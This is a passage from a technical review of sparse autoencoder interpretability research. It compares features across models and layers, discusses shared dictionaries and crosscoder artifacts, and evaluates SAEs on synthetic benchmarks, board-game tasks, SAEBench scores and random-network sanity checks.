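Lan and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and found that the middle layers were the most similar. Layers 2 and 3 of Pythia-70m, which has six layers, were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of Pythia-160m, which has twelve, so a layer tends to be most similar to layers at about the same relative depth in the other model. The first layer showed no significant similarity to any layer of the other model, including its first. Someone who compares two models at badly chosen depths may therefore underestimate how much they share.

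Features are easier to compare between layers of the same model, because a direction that one layer writes to the residual stream remains in the next layer unless something removes it. The layers share the same axes, so the cosine similarity between decoder vectors from adjacent layers is meaningful.

For the same reason, the starting weights can inflate the agreement. All Gemma Scope SAEs used the same seed, so two SAEs of the same size for adjacent layers would begin with identical decoder vectors in identical positions. They also train on similar activations. A high match between layers of Gemma 2 is therefore weak evidence that a feature persists from layer to layer.

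Comparing the positions of matched latents is a simple way to check whether two SAEs shared an initialization, as it was for the SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues. A random one-to-one matching of 16,384 latents should contain about one pair with the same position in both dictionaries, so hundreds of such pairs would suggest a shared initialization. Training the SAEs from different seeds avoids this problem.

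A common seed is less of a concern in the comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, because starting weights with 2,304 dimensions can't be the same vectors as those with 3,584. Lan and colleagues also compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, where the dimensions are equal. They found higher SVCCA scores for layers closer together. A common seed would not explain that pattern, since it affects all pairs of layers, but it may have raised the scores overall.

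### Translating every model into one space

If the activation spaces of two models are similar up to a simple map, researchers can translate both into a common space and train a single SAE there. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) did this for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. Each model has its own linear map into a 3,072-dimensional space and another back, and all models share two small networks that complete the translation. The maps and networks are trained to recover a model's own activations, to recover another model's activations for the same text, and to place vectors for the same text closer together than vectors for different texts.

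Kim and colleagues then froze everything and added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its two maps. They trained the map into the common space to bring OLMo's vectors close to the average of the other four models' vectors for the same text.

The spaces aligned almost perfectly. Given one model's vector for a held-out text, the nearest of 3,600 vectors from another model belonged to the same text at least 99.6% of the time. The figure was 61% to 79% on texts from nine narrower categories, such as refusals and mathematics, where many texts are alike.

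Kim and colleagues' SAE had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active on each input. For each pair of models, they measured overlap by dividing the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. The average overlap was between 0.591 and 0.614 for every pair. An overlap of 0.6 means that two models share 24 of their 32 active latents, while random sets would have an overlap of about 0.001. They trained the SAE only on the first four models, but the overlap was no lower for pairs with OLMo (0.602 to 0.613).

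Even when the vectors identify the right text nearly every time, about a quarter of the active latents differ. Finding the right text only requires its vector to be the closest, whereas the active latents depend on the vector's exact position. TopK's abrupt cutoff may exaggerate the difference.

OLMo's result is less independent than it looks. The SAE was not trained on OLMo's activations, but OLMo's map had already been trained to imitate the models that the SAE was trained on. The overlap shows that this imitation carries over to new text, but not that an SAE trained on OLMo alone would have found the same latents.

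Kim and colleagues also chose the models for compatibility. They tested nine candidates by fitting a linear map between each candidate's activations and Llama's, then using the map to find the matching text among 4,096. Four succeeded more than 98% of the time. The other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B) succeeded less than 5% of the time and were left out. The models divided the same way when Qwen was the reference instead of Llama. The overlap of 0.6 was therefore measured only on models that already had a good linear map between them. Models that fail this test may still have the same features, since a smaller Gemma 3 model was one of the four in SharedSAE, where the maps are trained differently.

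The common SAE also loses information that a model's own SAE keeps. When Kim and colleagues put its reconstructions back into each model, the prediction loss rose by 0.19 to 0.40, two to six times as much as with an SAE trained on that model alone. Both increases are small compared with the rise of 4.5 to 8.7 from deleting the activation altogether.

There is causal evidence that the spaces are similar. Kim and colleagues took the last token's activation vector from the middle of one model, translated it, and had the upper half of a second model continue from it. The predicted next token matched the second model's own prediction in 72% to 88% of cases, while the two original models agreed with each other in 59% to 67%. The second model kept its own activations for the earlier tokens, so the translated vector did not have to encode the whole context. The experiment moved whole vectors and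 did not test individual latents.

### One dictionary for several models

A more direct approach is to train one dictionary on several models. A crosscoder is an SAE that takes the activations of several models, or several layers, as input at once. It produces one list of latent activations, and each latent has a separate decoder vector for every model. Latent 100 is therefore the same latent in every model by construction, so no matching is needed.

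Universal SAEs, first proposed for vision models, give each model its own encoder. At every training step, one randomly chosen model encodes the input, and each model must reconstruct its own activations from the result. SPARC, a similar method, adds up the latent activations from all the models and keeps the largest sums.

SharedSAE builds on these. Each of its four models has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share a dictionary of 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time. Ognev and colleagues rescale the models' activations before adding them up, so that a model with large activations can't dominate the choice of active latents. In half of the training steps, one randomly selected model determines the active latents for all four. Each model's latent activations must also reconstruct the activations of the other three.

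In the table, the latents for each model are chosen independently of the other models, as they would be in practice. The correlation shown is the median, across latents, of the correlation between activations in two different models.

| Method | Explained variance | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.831 | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.00 |
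| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.00 |

The correlations for the universal SAE and SPARC come from shorter training runs than their explained variances do. A crosscoder, whose encoder takes input from all four models at once, had an explained variance of only 0.574 when given input from one model.

SPARC's median correlation of zero depends partly on which latents are counted. When latents were selected separately for each model, Gemma used only about 7,700 of SPARC's latents and OLMo about 31,000. For pairs that included Gemma, the median correlation was between 0.74 and 0.77, because the comparison covered only frequently used latents. For the other pairs it was zero, because most of the latents compared were rarely used and differed between the models.

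In SharedSAE, all four models chose the same 59 of their 128 latents on an average token, against about 3 by chance. Some other measures sound more impressive than they are. If n₁ to n₄ are the numbers of tokens on which each model uses a latent, the effective number of models that use it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4)^2}{n_1^2+n_2^2+n_3^2+n_4^2}$$

This measure is 4 if all models use the latent equally often, and 1 if only one model uses it. With counts of 100, 100, 50 and 50, it is still 3.6. On two measures of this kind, SharedSAE scored 3.88 and 3.90, but randomly permuted latents scored 3.65 and 3.43.

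### Does a shared dictionary mean shared features?

Joint training can produce agreement that separate training would not. When active latents are selected jointly across all four models, the models' latent activations correlate at 0.90 in SharedSAE and 0.94 in SPARC. Much of this correlation is automatic, because joint selection switches each latent on or off for every model at once. In SPARC, the correlation disappears when latents are selected separately for each model.

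Part of the agreement SharedSAE finds between models also comes from its requirement that each model reconstruct the others. When Ognev and colleagues removed that term in an earlier version, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The number of tokens common to all four models among the 50 on which a latent was most active fell from 20 to 10.

Some agreement remains when each encoder reads only its own model. A high correlation on new text then shows that all four models contain the same information and that a linear encoder can extract it. The agreement persisted on Wikipedia articles, which the SAE had not been trained on, with a median correlation of 0.72. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the sharing is a property of the models and not of the training text. But Wikipedia is also English text, and features of English that any network would pass on could produce agreement on both Wikipedia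 and the training text. Fewer than 2% of the latents responded to just one token, so simple word detectors can't account for much of the agreement.

Whether the models have the same *features* is a further question. Separately trained SAEs for the same four models correlate at only 0.43 and explain slightly more of the variance than jointly trained ones. So dictionaries that agree across models describe the activations almost as well as those that don't, and joint training selects the ones that agree.

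Suppose two models each represent some quantity in a plane, with activations spread evenly in all directions. SAEs trained separately on each model will learn different axes, so their latents will match badly, while a joint SAE will learn corresponding axes and its latents will match well. In both cases the models share the plane, but neither has preferred axes within it. This is the cross-model version of the recurring subspaces found between seeds.

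The same objection applies when a new model is added to a finished dictionary. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three models at a time, froze the dictionary, and fitted an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The new model's latents correlated with the others' at 0.785, the same as when all four trained together. But the new encoder learned from latents already determined by the first three models. The result shows that the new model can use the existing units with little loss, but not whether training on that model alone would have produced them.

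### Latents that look specific to one model

Joint dictionaries can also err in the other direction. Researchers often use crosscoders to find out what changed when a company turned a base model into a chat model. They compare the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, and if the one for the base model is close to zero, they take the latent to be new in the chat model. With an L1 penalty, the loss is

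$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert x_m - \hat x_m\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^{\,m}\rVert$$

where m runs over the two models and d with superscript m is the latent's decoder vector for model m.

This penalty can make a feature look absent from a model where it is only weak. Suppose a feature, whenever present, adds a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. If the latent adds length r where the true length is t, the loss is (t − r)² + λr. The best r is t − λ/2, or zero if t is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent adds 2.5 in the chat model and nothing in the base model, so the feature looks new in the chat model although the base model already had it.

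The penalty can also split a shared feature into two latents. If a feature adds a vector of length 1 in both models, the penalty is 2λ whether the feature has one shared latent or a separate latent for each model. If the feature is sometimes present in only one model, the separate latents reconstruct better at no extra penalty, and each looks specific to one model.

A crosscoder with BatchTopK has no penalty on length, so it would keep the 0.4. It also counts one shared latent as one and two separate latents as two, so it breaks the tie in favour of sharing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder of each kind on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents. One can also check a suspicious latent after training by fitting the multiple of its activation that best explains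 what is left of the base model's activations. This would recover the missing 0.4 in the example above.

BatchTopK has its own bias towards latents that look shared. If one feature of the base model and a different feature of the chat model nearly always occur together, a single latent can represent both and use only one place among the active latents. That latent would look shared even though the features differ. The starting weights may also favour sharing, because Minder and colleagues initialised the two models' encoders and decoders with the same values.

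Small samples also make some latents look specific to one model. On 20,000 tokens, Ognev and colleagues found 1,397 latents in SharedSAE that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens in only one model. On 100,000 tokens, only 22% of these still looked specific, while 36% turned out to be shared and 42% were too rare to classify.

They then examined the 66 specific latents that had little or no measurable correlation with the other models on the larger sample. A latent may respond to the same tokens in another model but be slightly too weak to make the top 128, so they checked the encoders' outputs before any selection. The other models also responded in 41 of the 66 cases, and responded weakly in one more. The remaining 24 latents, 0.07% of the dictionary, were active in only one model, and 21 of them belonged to Gemma.

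The 24 can't be used to estimate how many features are unique to one model, because SharedSAE's training rewards latents that help to reconstruct all four models. A feature that exists in only one is therefore unlikely to get a latent. Such features could account for some of the 3 percentage points of variance that the separate SAEs explain and SharedSAE doesn't.

### Effects across models

Li could subtract the effect of removing one latent from the effect of removing another because both latents were in the same model. Models with different vocabularies have no output entries in common, so researchers have to compare effects more loosely.

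Ognev and colleagues added a latent's decoder vector to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. For 280 latents, the median overlap between the lists of two models was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. The comparison needs no interpretation of the latents, but it underestimates the agreement. For example, one latent related to rock layers promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen, which count as different tokens. However, most of the 280 latents were chosen partly because their activations correlated well across models, so the overlap may be lower for typical latents.

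In a smaller test, they pushed the activations along the directions of 12 latents while the models wrote text, and a language model judged whether each latent's concept appeared. Pushing at a latent's natural strength raised the share of texts containing the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, while pushing along random latents changed it by at most 4 points. Latents for broad topics often worked in all four models at a higher strength. Latents for particular tokens, such as the names of months, did not work in any model at any strength, so the evidence that the models share those features comes only from when the latents are active.

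## Do the methods recover features known in advance?

Agreement between dictionaries doesn't show that their latents are correct, because separate training runs can make the same mistake. Chanin and colleagues, for example, found absorption in every SAE they tested. To check a dictionary, researchers need a ground-truth list of the features and the inputs on which each is present. Nobody has such a list for a language model. Researchers can instead invent a list and generate artificial activations from it, or pick a task for which they already know much of what the network has to represent.

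### Building a synthetic test

In a synthetic test, the experimenter chooses each feature's direction, how often it occurs, and which features occur together. Each sample is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The experimenter then trains an SAE on these samples alone and compares its latents with the true features.

The tests that demonstrated absorption and the effect of a wrong L0 worked this way, but with only 4 and 50 features respectively. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that such tests are too small, unrealistic and different from one another to compare types of SAE. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions start out random and a short optimisation pushes them apart, but a feature's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour still averages about 0.15.

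The most common feature occurs in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%. For each sample, the generator draws a number from a bell curve for every feature, and the feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold. For a feature that should occur in 5% of samples, the threshold is 1.64. The numbers for different features are correlated, so some features occur together more often than they would by chance. The benchmark's settings imply that these correlations are weak, typically about 0.05, positive or negative.

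Hierarchy creates much stronger dependence between features. The features form 128 trees, each with a root and three levels below it. Every feature above the lowest level has four children, which makes 85 features per tree and 10,880 in total. A child can be present only if its parent is, as "labrador" implies "dog", and at most one child of the same parent can be present at a time. A child is also stronger when its parent is stronger. A sample contains 34 features on average.

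### Three measures of recovery

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the measure that Song and colleagues proposed for comparing two training runs, with the true features in place of the second run. Despite its name, it averages cosines. If d_j is the decoder vector of latent j and g_i the true direction of feature i, both of length one, then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |d_j \cdot g_i|$$

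for L latents and N features, where the sum runs over the best one-to-one pairing.

The uniqueness score drops the one-to-one rule. Each latent is matched to its closest true feature, and the score is the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents.

The F1 score concerns activity. It treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. Precision is the share of the latent's active samples that contain the feature, recall is the share of the feature's samples on which the latent is active, and

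$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

For example, suppose that three features have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Feature 1 occurs in ten samples with strength 4. Feature 2 occurs in four of those ten, and nowhere else, with strength 3. An SAE with absorption might learn these latents:

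| Decoder vector | Active on | Closest feature | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | the six samples with feature 1 but not feature 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | the four samples with both | 1 | 0.57 |
| (0, 0, 1) | every sample with feature 3 | 3 | 1 |

The best one-to-one pairing gives cosines of 1, 0.6 and 1, so the MCC is 0.87. Only two different features are closest matches, so the uniqueness score is 0.67. The average F1 is 0.77. Yet the SAE can reconstruct every sample perfectly, because 5 times (0.8, 0.6, 0) is (4, 3, 0).

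The second latent's F1 is low partly because the scoring rule matches it to feature 1, which is closer to it in direction than feature 2 is. The latent is active on exactly the samples that contain feature 2, so it would have an F1 of 1 as a detector for that feature.

None of the three measures penalises an SAE for having too few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than there are features. An SAE of that size could score perfectly on all three measures and still miss three quarters of the features. The standard test therefore shows whether the latents match features, but not whether the SAE has found all the features. Random decoder vectors would have an MCC of about 0.15, so chance has little influence on the scores.

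### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, but their reconstruction was poor. Matching pursuit SAEs, the type proposed in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. In a version with a deeper hierarchy, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs ranked between these two types on both recovery and reconstruction, and SAEs with an L1 penalty did badly on every measure.

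Reconstruction can be misleading even in a simpler setting. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs that explained about 70% of the variance of synthetic activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features.

To find out why matching pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the same features overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, but their MCC and F1 fell. They seem to use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce reconstruction error. This overfitting would be very hard to spot in a language model, where nobody can measure recovery separately or change the amount of overlap.

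Other variations of the benchmark affected the direction of a latent and its activity differently. When the strength of each feature varied more from sample to sample, MCC rose for every SAE and F1 fell. The direction of a feature is easier to learn if the feature is sometimes very strong, but its weak occurrences are hard to tell from interference. A higher L0 improved recall but lowered precision.

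No SAE came close to linear probes trained on the correct labels, which reached an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because the researchers tuned a threshold for each probe, while an SAE latent counts as active whenever its value is above zero. They also tested the probes on the 4,096 most frequent features.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

The gap between SAEs and the probes shrank quickly. *Letting Claude Do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a forum post by one of the benchmark's authors, describes giving the task to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which ran a series of experiments with occasional suggestions. Claude's most original change was an encoder that refines its first estimate of the activations in a few further steps. The table compares the resulting SAE with the best SAE in the original study and two reference points.

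| Method | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAE in the original study | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE after the automated search | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Linear probes | 0.97 | – |
| Decoder with 4,096 vectors, trained on the true activations | – | about 0.87 |

The last row suggests that an MCC of 1 isn't achievable at this size, probably because of hedging. Latents can evidently be active at almost exactly the right times even when their decoder vectors are noticeably inaccurate. The probes don't set an upper limit on F1, since a reader of the post reported 0.989 using a method that switches off active latents when they contribute too little to the reconstruction.

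Better estimates of the activations do little to improve recovery when the dictionary is poor. In synthetic tests, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, kept an SAE's decoder vectors and replaced its encoder with a separate optimisation for every sample, which hardly improved recovery. Choi and colleagues got a large improvement from the same kind of replacement, but their SAE's decoder vectors were already almost correct. An older method that optimises the activations throughout training did no better with 5,000 features, where its vectors had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

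Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, changed both parts. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It repeatedly revises an estimate of the probability that each latent's feature is present. Latents whose decoder vectors overlap suppress one another, so evidence that one latent has already explained counts less towards the others. In the three-latent example from the first section, the input (2, 0) produced an activation of 1.2 in the latent for (0.6, 0.8). The latent for (1, 0) explains that input completely, so under BeFOND's rule it would suppress the latent for (0.6, 0.8).

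The second change is meant to keep rare features from being learned more slowly than common ones. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a decoder vector is proportional to how often its feature occurs, so the benchmark's most common feature would get 800 times the update of the rarest for the same error. BeFOND divides out this factor, at least approximately. Vafaii and colleagues prove that features are learned at equal speeds if the method's expected frequencies match the observed ones.

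BeFOND had the highest MCC in the comparison with 4,096 latents, and its lead grew as the overlap between features increased. It also led with 16,384 latents, one for each feature, including on F1 for the rarest quarter of features. This second test checks whether a method recovers every feature, but the experimenter supplies the correct number of latents, so no test of this kind shows that a method can discover how many features there are.

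The benchmark also suits BeFOND, which treats each feature as either present or absent, because the benchmark's features vary little in strength, typically by about 0.5 around an average between 4 and 5.

### Tasks in which part of the truth is known

When a network is trained on a board game, researchers know in advance some of the features it should learn. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small transformers that had learned chess and Othello only from lists of moves. The chess model must keep track of the position, because it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time and simple classifiers can read the board from its activations.

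Karvonen and colleagues listed every combination of piece and square, such as a knight on f3, giving 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. They scored SAEs on coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they took the F1 score of the best single latent for each property and averaged these scores. For board reconstruction, they first identified the latents that were at least 95% precise for each property. They then predicted that a property was present whenever any of its latents was active, and scored the predicted boards on new games.

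The two scores differ if several latents share a property. Suppose that three latents are each active on a different third of the boards with a knight on f3, and on no others. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅓, so the property's coverage is only 0.5. Together they identify it perfectly. The real scores look much like this:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
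|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs contain most of the information about the board, but usually not as one latent per property. They may have split single features of the network into several latents. The network may also represent common arrangements of pieces instead of single squares, in which case the latents could match the network's features without matching the experimenter's list of properties. Probes can't distinguish these explanations, because a probe can combine several features into one direction. The experimenter knows the state of the board but has to assume that the network represents it with the same properties.

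The test still detected differences that the usual measures missed. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on sparsity and on how well the network predicted moves from their reconstructions, but the larger SAEs had better coverage and board reconstruction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, raise the same concern about concepts chosen by people, so they use a task for which other researchers had already traced the mechanism in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The mechanism depends on three attributes: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

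Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from these attributes. The vector for "the name to predict is Mary" is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{name} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

where a is the activation vector and 𝔼 the average over prompts. Adding the vectors of a prompt's three attributes to the overall average approximates its activations. Subtracting the vector for Mary and adding the one for another name should change the model's answer. A richer set of attributes produced approximately the same vectors in different terms, which is some evidence that the choice wasn't arbitrary.

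They then compared SAEs with this dictionary in three tests. The first checked whether the reconstructions were enough for the task and whether the task failed without them. The second checked whether changing a few latents could change one attribute, and the third whether a latent's apparent meaning matched its effect. Edits made with some SAEs trained on the task's own prompts worked about as well as edits made with the supervised dictionary. An SAE can pass the first two tests with any directions that have the right effects, even if its vectors differ from the supervised dictionary's. These two tests therefore measure whether a dictionary is useful for controlling the model, which is a weaker requirement than recovering the model's features.

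A broader comparison, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), gave less favourable results. It tested how well methods isolate known causal variables across four tasks and five models, and SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses the known variable to find the part of the activation space that carries it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a later competition on the same benchmark, in which methods with non-linear components improved substantially on earlier results. Some of these variables may therefore not correspond to simple directions.

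### From synthetic data to language models

Synthetic tests assume that features are directions and fix their number in advance. Researchers dispute whether features in real networks are directions and whether there is a fixed number of them. A high score shows that a method can find such features if they exist. A low score is stronger evidence, because a method that fails when its central assumption is true by construction is unlikely to succeed where the assumption is at best approximate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem is how SAEs are designed and trained, not the hypothesis that features are directions.

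This argument works only if the synthetic data are not harder than real activations in some other way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the overlap of 0.15 in their benchmark is similar to the overlap among a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. A billion random directions in a model of that size would overlap by about 0.13. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also calculate that even ten trillion features would overlap by less than 0.1 in a model with 6,000 dimensions, so the benchmark may be too crowded to represent large models.

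In other respects it is too easy. Its rarest features occur once in 2,000 samples, whereas the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for concepts mentioned about once in 12 million tokens. Parent and child features have unrelated directions, and there are no circles or other manifolds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the correct settings. F1 also rose from 0.88 to 0.97 on the same data, which is a reason to attribute a low score to the particular SAEs tested.

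The benchmark's designers defend it mainly on the grounds that it reproduces what researchers have seen in language models. In both, Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of latent quality despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests, and SAEs lose to supervised probes. This agreement supports the benchmark, but researchers knew these patterns before it existed, and its designers included hierarchy and overlap because both were known to cause trouble. The similar results could also have different causes in the benchmark and in language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same ground truth to check the scores designed for language models.

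Methods that do best on synthetic data have so far had mixed results on language models, which provide a stricter test. The refined encoder from the automated search seemed to fail on language models at its original setting, and at gentler settings any benefit was too small to distinguish from noise. The author suspects that the search overfitted to that particular set of synthetic features.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 524,288 latents, BeFOND outscored BatchTopK, 0.827 to 0.748, on a test of changing one attribute without disturbing others. When a classifier could use only one latent to detect a concept, its accuracy was 0.789 with BeFOND and 0.774 with the best competing SAE trained on the same budget. One of the benchmark's authors also worked on BeFOND. Both tests use concepts that people chose, and they show that BeFOND's latents are more useful for those concepts. This is the closest anyone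 can come to measuring recovery without a list of the true features.

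## Do the usual scores separate features from artefacts?

No one has a list of a language model's true features, so developers judge SAEs by indirect scores. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight of these scores into one benchmark and applies it to more than 200 SAEs. A high score is evidence that an SAE has found the network's features only if an SAE that hasn't found them would score lower. To check this, researchers have trained SAEs on untrained networks and have fixed parts of an SAE at random values.

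### How the scores work

The reconstruction scores don't require anyone to know what a latent means. Reconstruction error and explained variance compare activation vectors with their reconstructions. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstructions replace its activations:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

H_orig is the model's average loss with its own activations, H* its loss with the reconstructions, and H₀ its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.9 and 10.5, the score is 0.95. Setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much that even a noticeable rise from the reconstructions barely lowers the score.

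Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. An SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every input perfectly using one active latent per input and still explain nothing about the network.

Most of the other scores need labelled examples:

- Sparse probing uses texts labelled for a concept, such as positive sentiment. The researcher finds the k latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a classifier on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy on new texts.
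- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that should detect a person's profession but has partly learned to detect gender. The researcher sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. If the biased classifier is right 70% of the time, an unbiased one 95%, and the repaired one 80%, the score is 0.4.
- Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as four professions. The researcher removes the latents that matter most for one class. If that classifier's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points and the others' by an average of 4, the score is 0.16.
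- RAVEL tests edits to what the model knows. The researcher copies selected latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still expects Parisians to speak French. The score is the average of a cause score, for changing the intended attribute, and an isolation score, for leaving the others alone.

SAEBench also measures absorption, using the first letters of words, and unlearning, the removal of biological knowledge without harm to other knowledge.

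Automated interpretability needs a written description of each latent. As in the study by Paulo and Belrose, a language model writes the description from texts that activate the latent, then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

The scores also test different parts of the SAE. Shuffling the decoder vectors among the latents would make every latent add the wrong direction to the reconstruction, but each latent would still be active on the same texts.

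| Score | Information about meaning | Do the decoder vectors affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, explained variance, loss recovered | None | Yes |
| Sparse probing | Labelled texts | No |
| Spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation | Labelled texts | Yes |
| RAVEL | Known facts about cities and other entities | Yes |
| Automated interpretability | A written description | No |

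### SAEs trained on random networks

A network with random weights has no learned features, so an SAE trained on it can't find any. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. One version had the weights from before training. Another had random weight matrices, each with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaced. A third was like the second but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

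As a control that should fail, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE by having a language model read each latent's description and some passages with marked tokens, then judge whether the marked tokens had activated the latent. On the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. The trained and random models were also generally closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control. Lan and colleagues' comparison of a trained and a random Pythia-70m fits this pattern.

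Random networks can produce such results because text already has a sparse structure before any network processes it. If an input x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

This is the same sparse sum with different directions. In experiments on artificial data and word embeddings, a small random network with a ReLU seemed to make its inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it.

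The trained and random models had different latents. Those in random models tended to respond to a single token, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this by taking the entropy of each latent's activation distribution over tokens. A latent that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1. Entropy rose towards the later layers in trained models but not in random ones.

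Computing the entropy requires no description of the latent, yet it showed a difference that the interpretability score did not. It can't serve as a quality score by itself, because the noise control also had high entropy. The trained model differed in that some of its latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

A latent for "small" in a random network correctly describes something in the activations, but the network only passed it on from the text. A high interpretability score therefore shows that a latent has a recognisable pattern, not that the pattern arose in training. Different SAEs can also have similar scores. On Pythia-1b, an SAE with only four active latents and twice as many latents as dimensions reconstructed activations much worse than the standard one but had a similar score.

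Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in randomly initialised ones. They tested only Pythia models with one text collection, used one language model to write the descriptions, and measured variation between random seeds only for the smallest model.

### SAEs with random parts

For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), researchers left the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

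- a frozen decoder, whose decoder vectors stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains normally;
- a frozen encoder, whose encoder vectors stay random while training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose decoder vectors can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

They trained these on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens and 32 latents per dimension. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The sparse probing scores use one latent per concept.

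| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability and the fully trained one scored 0.90, while guessing would give 0.5. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7.

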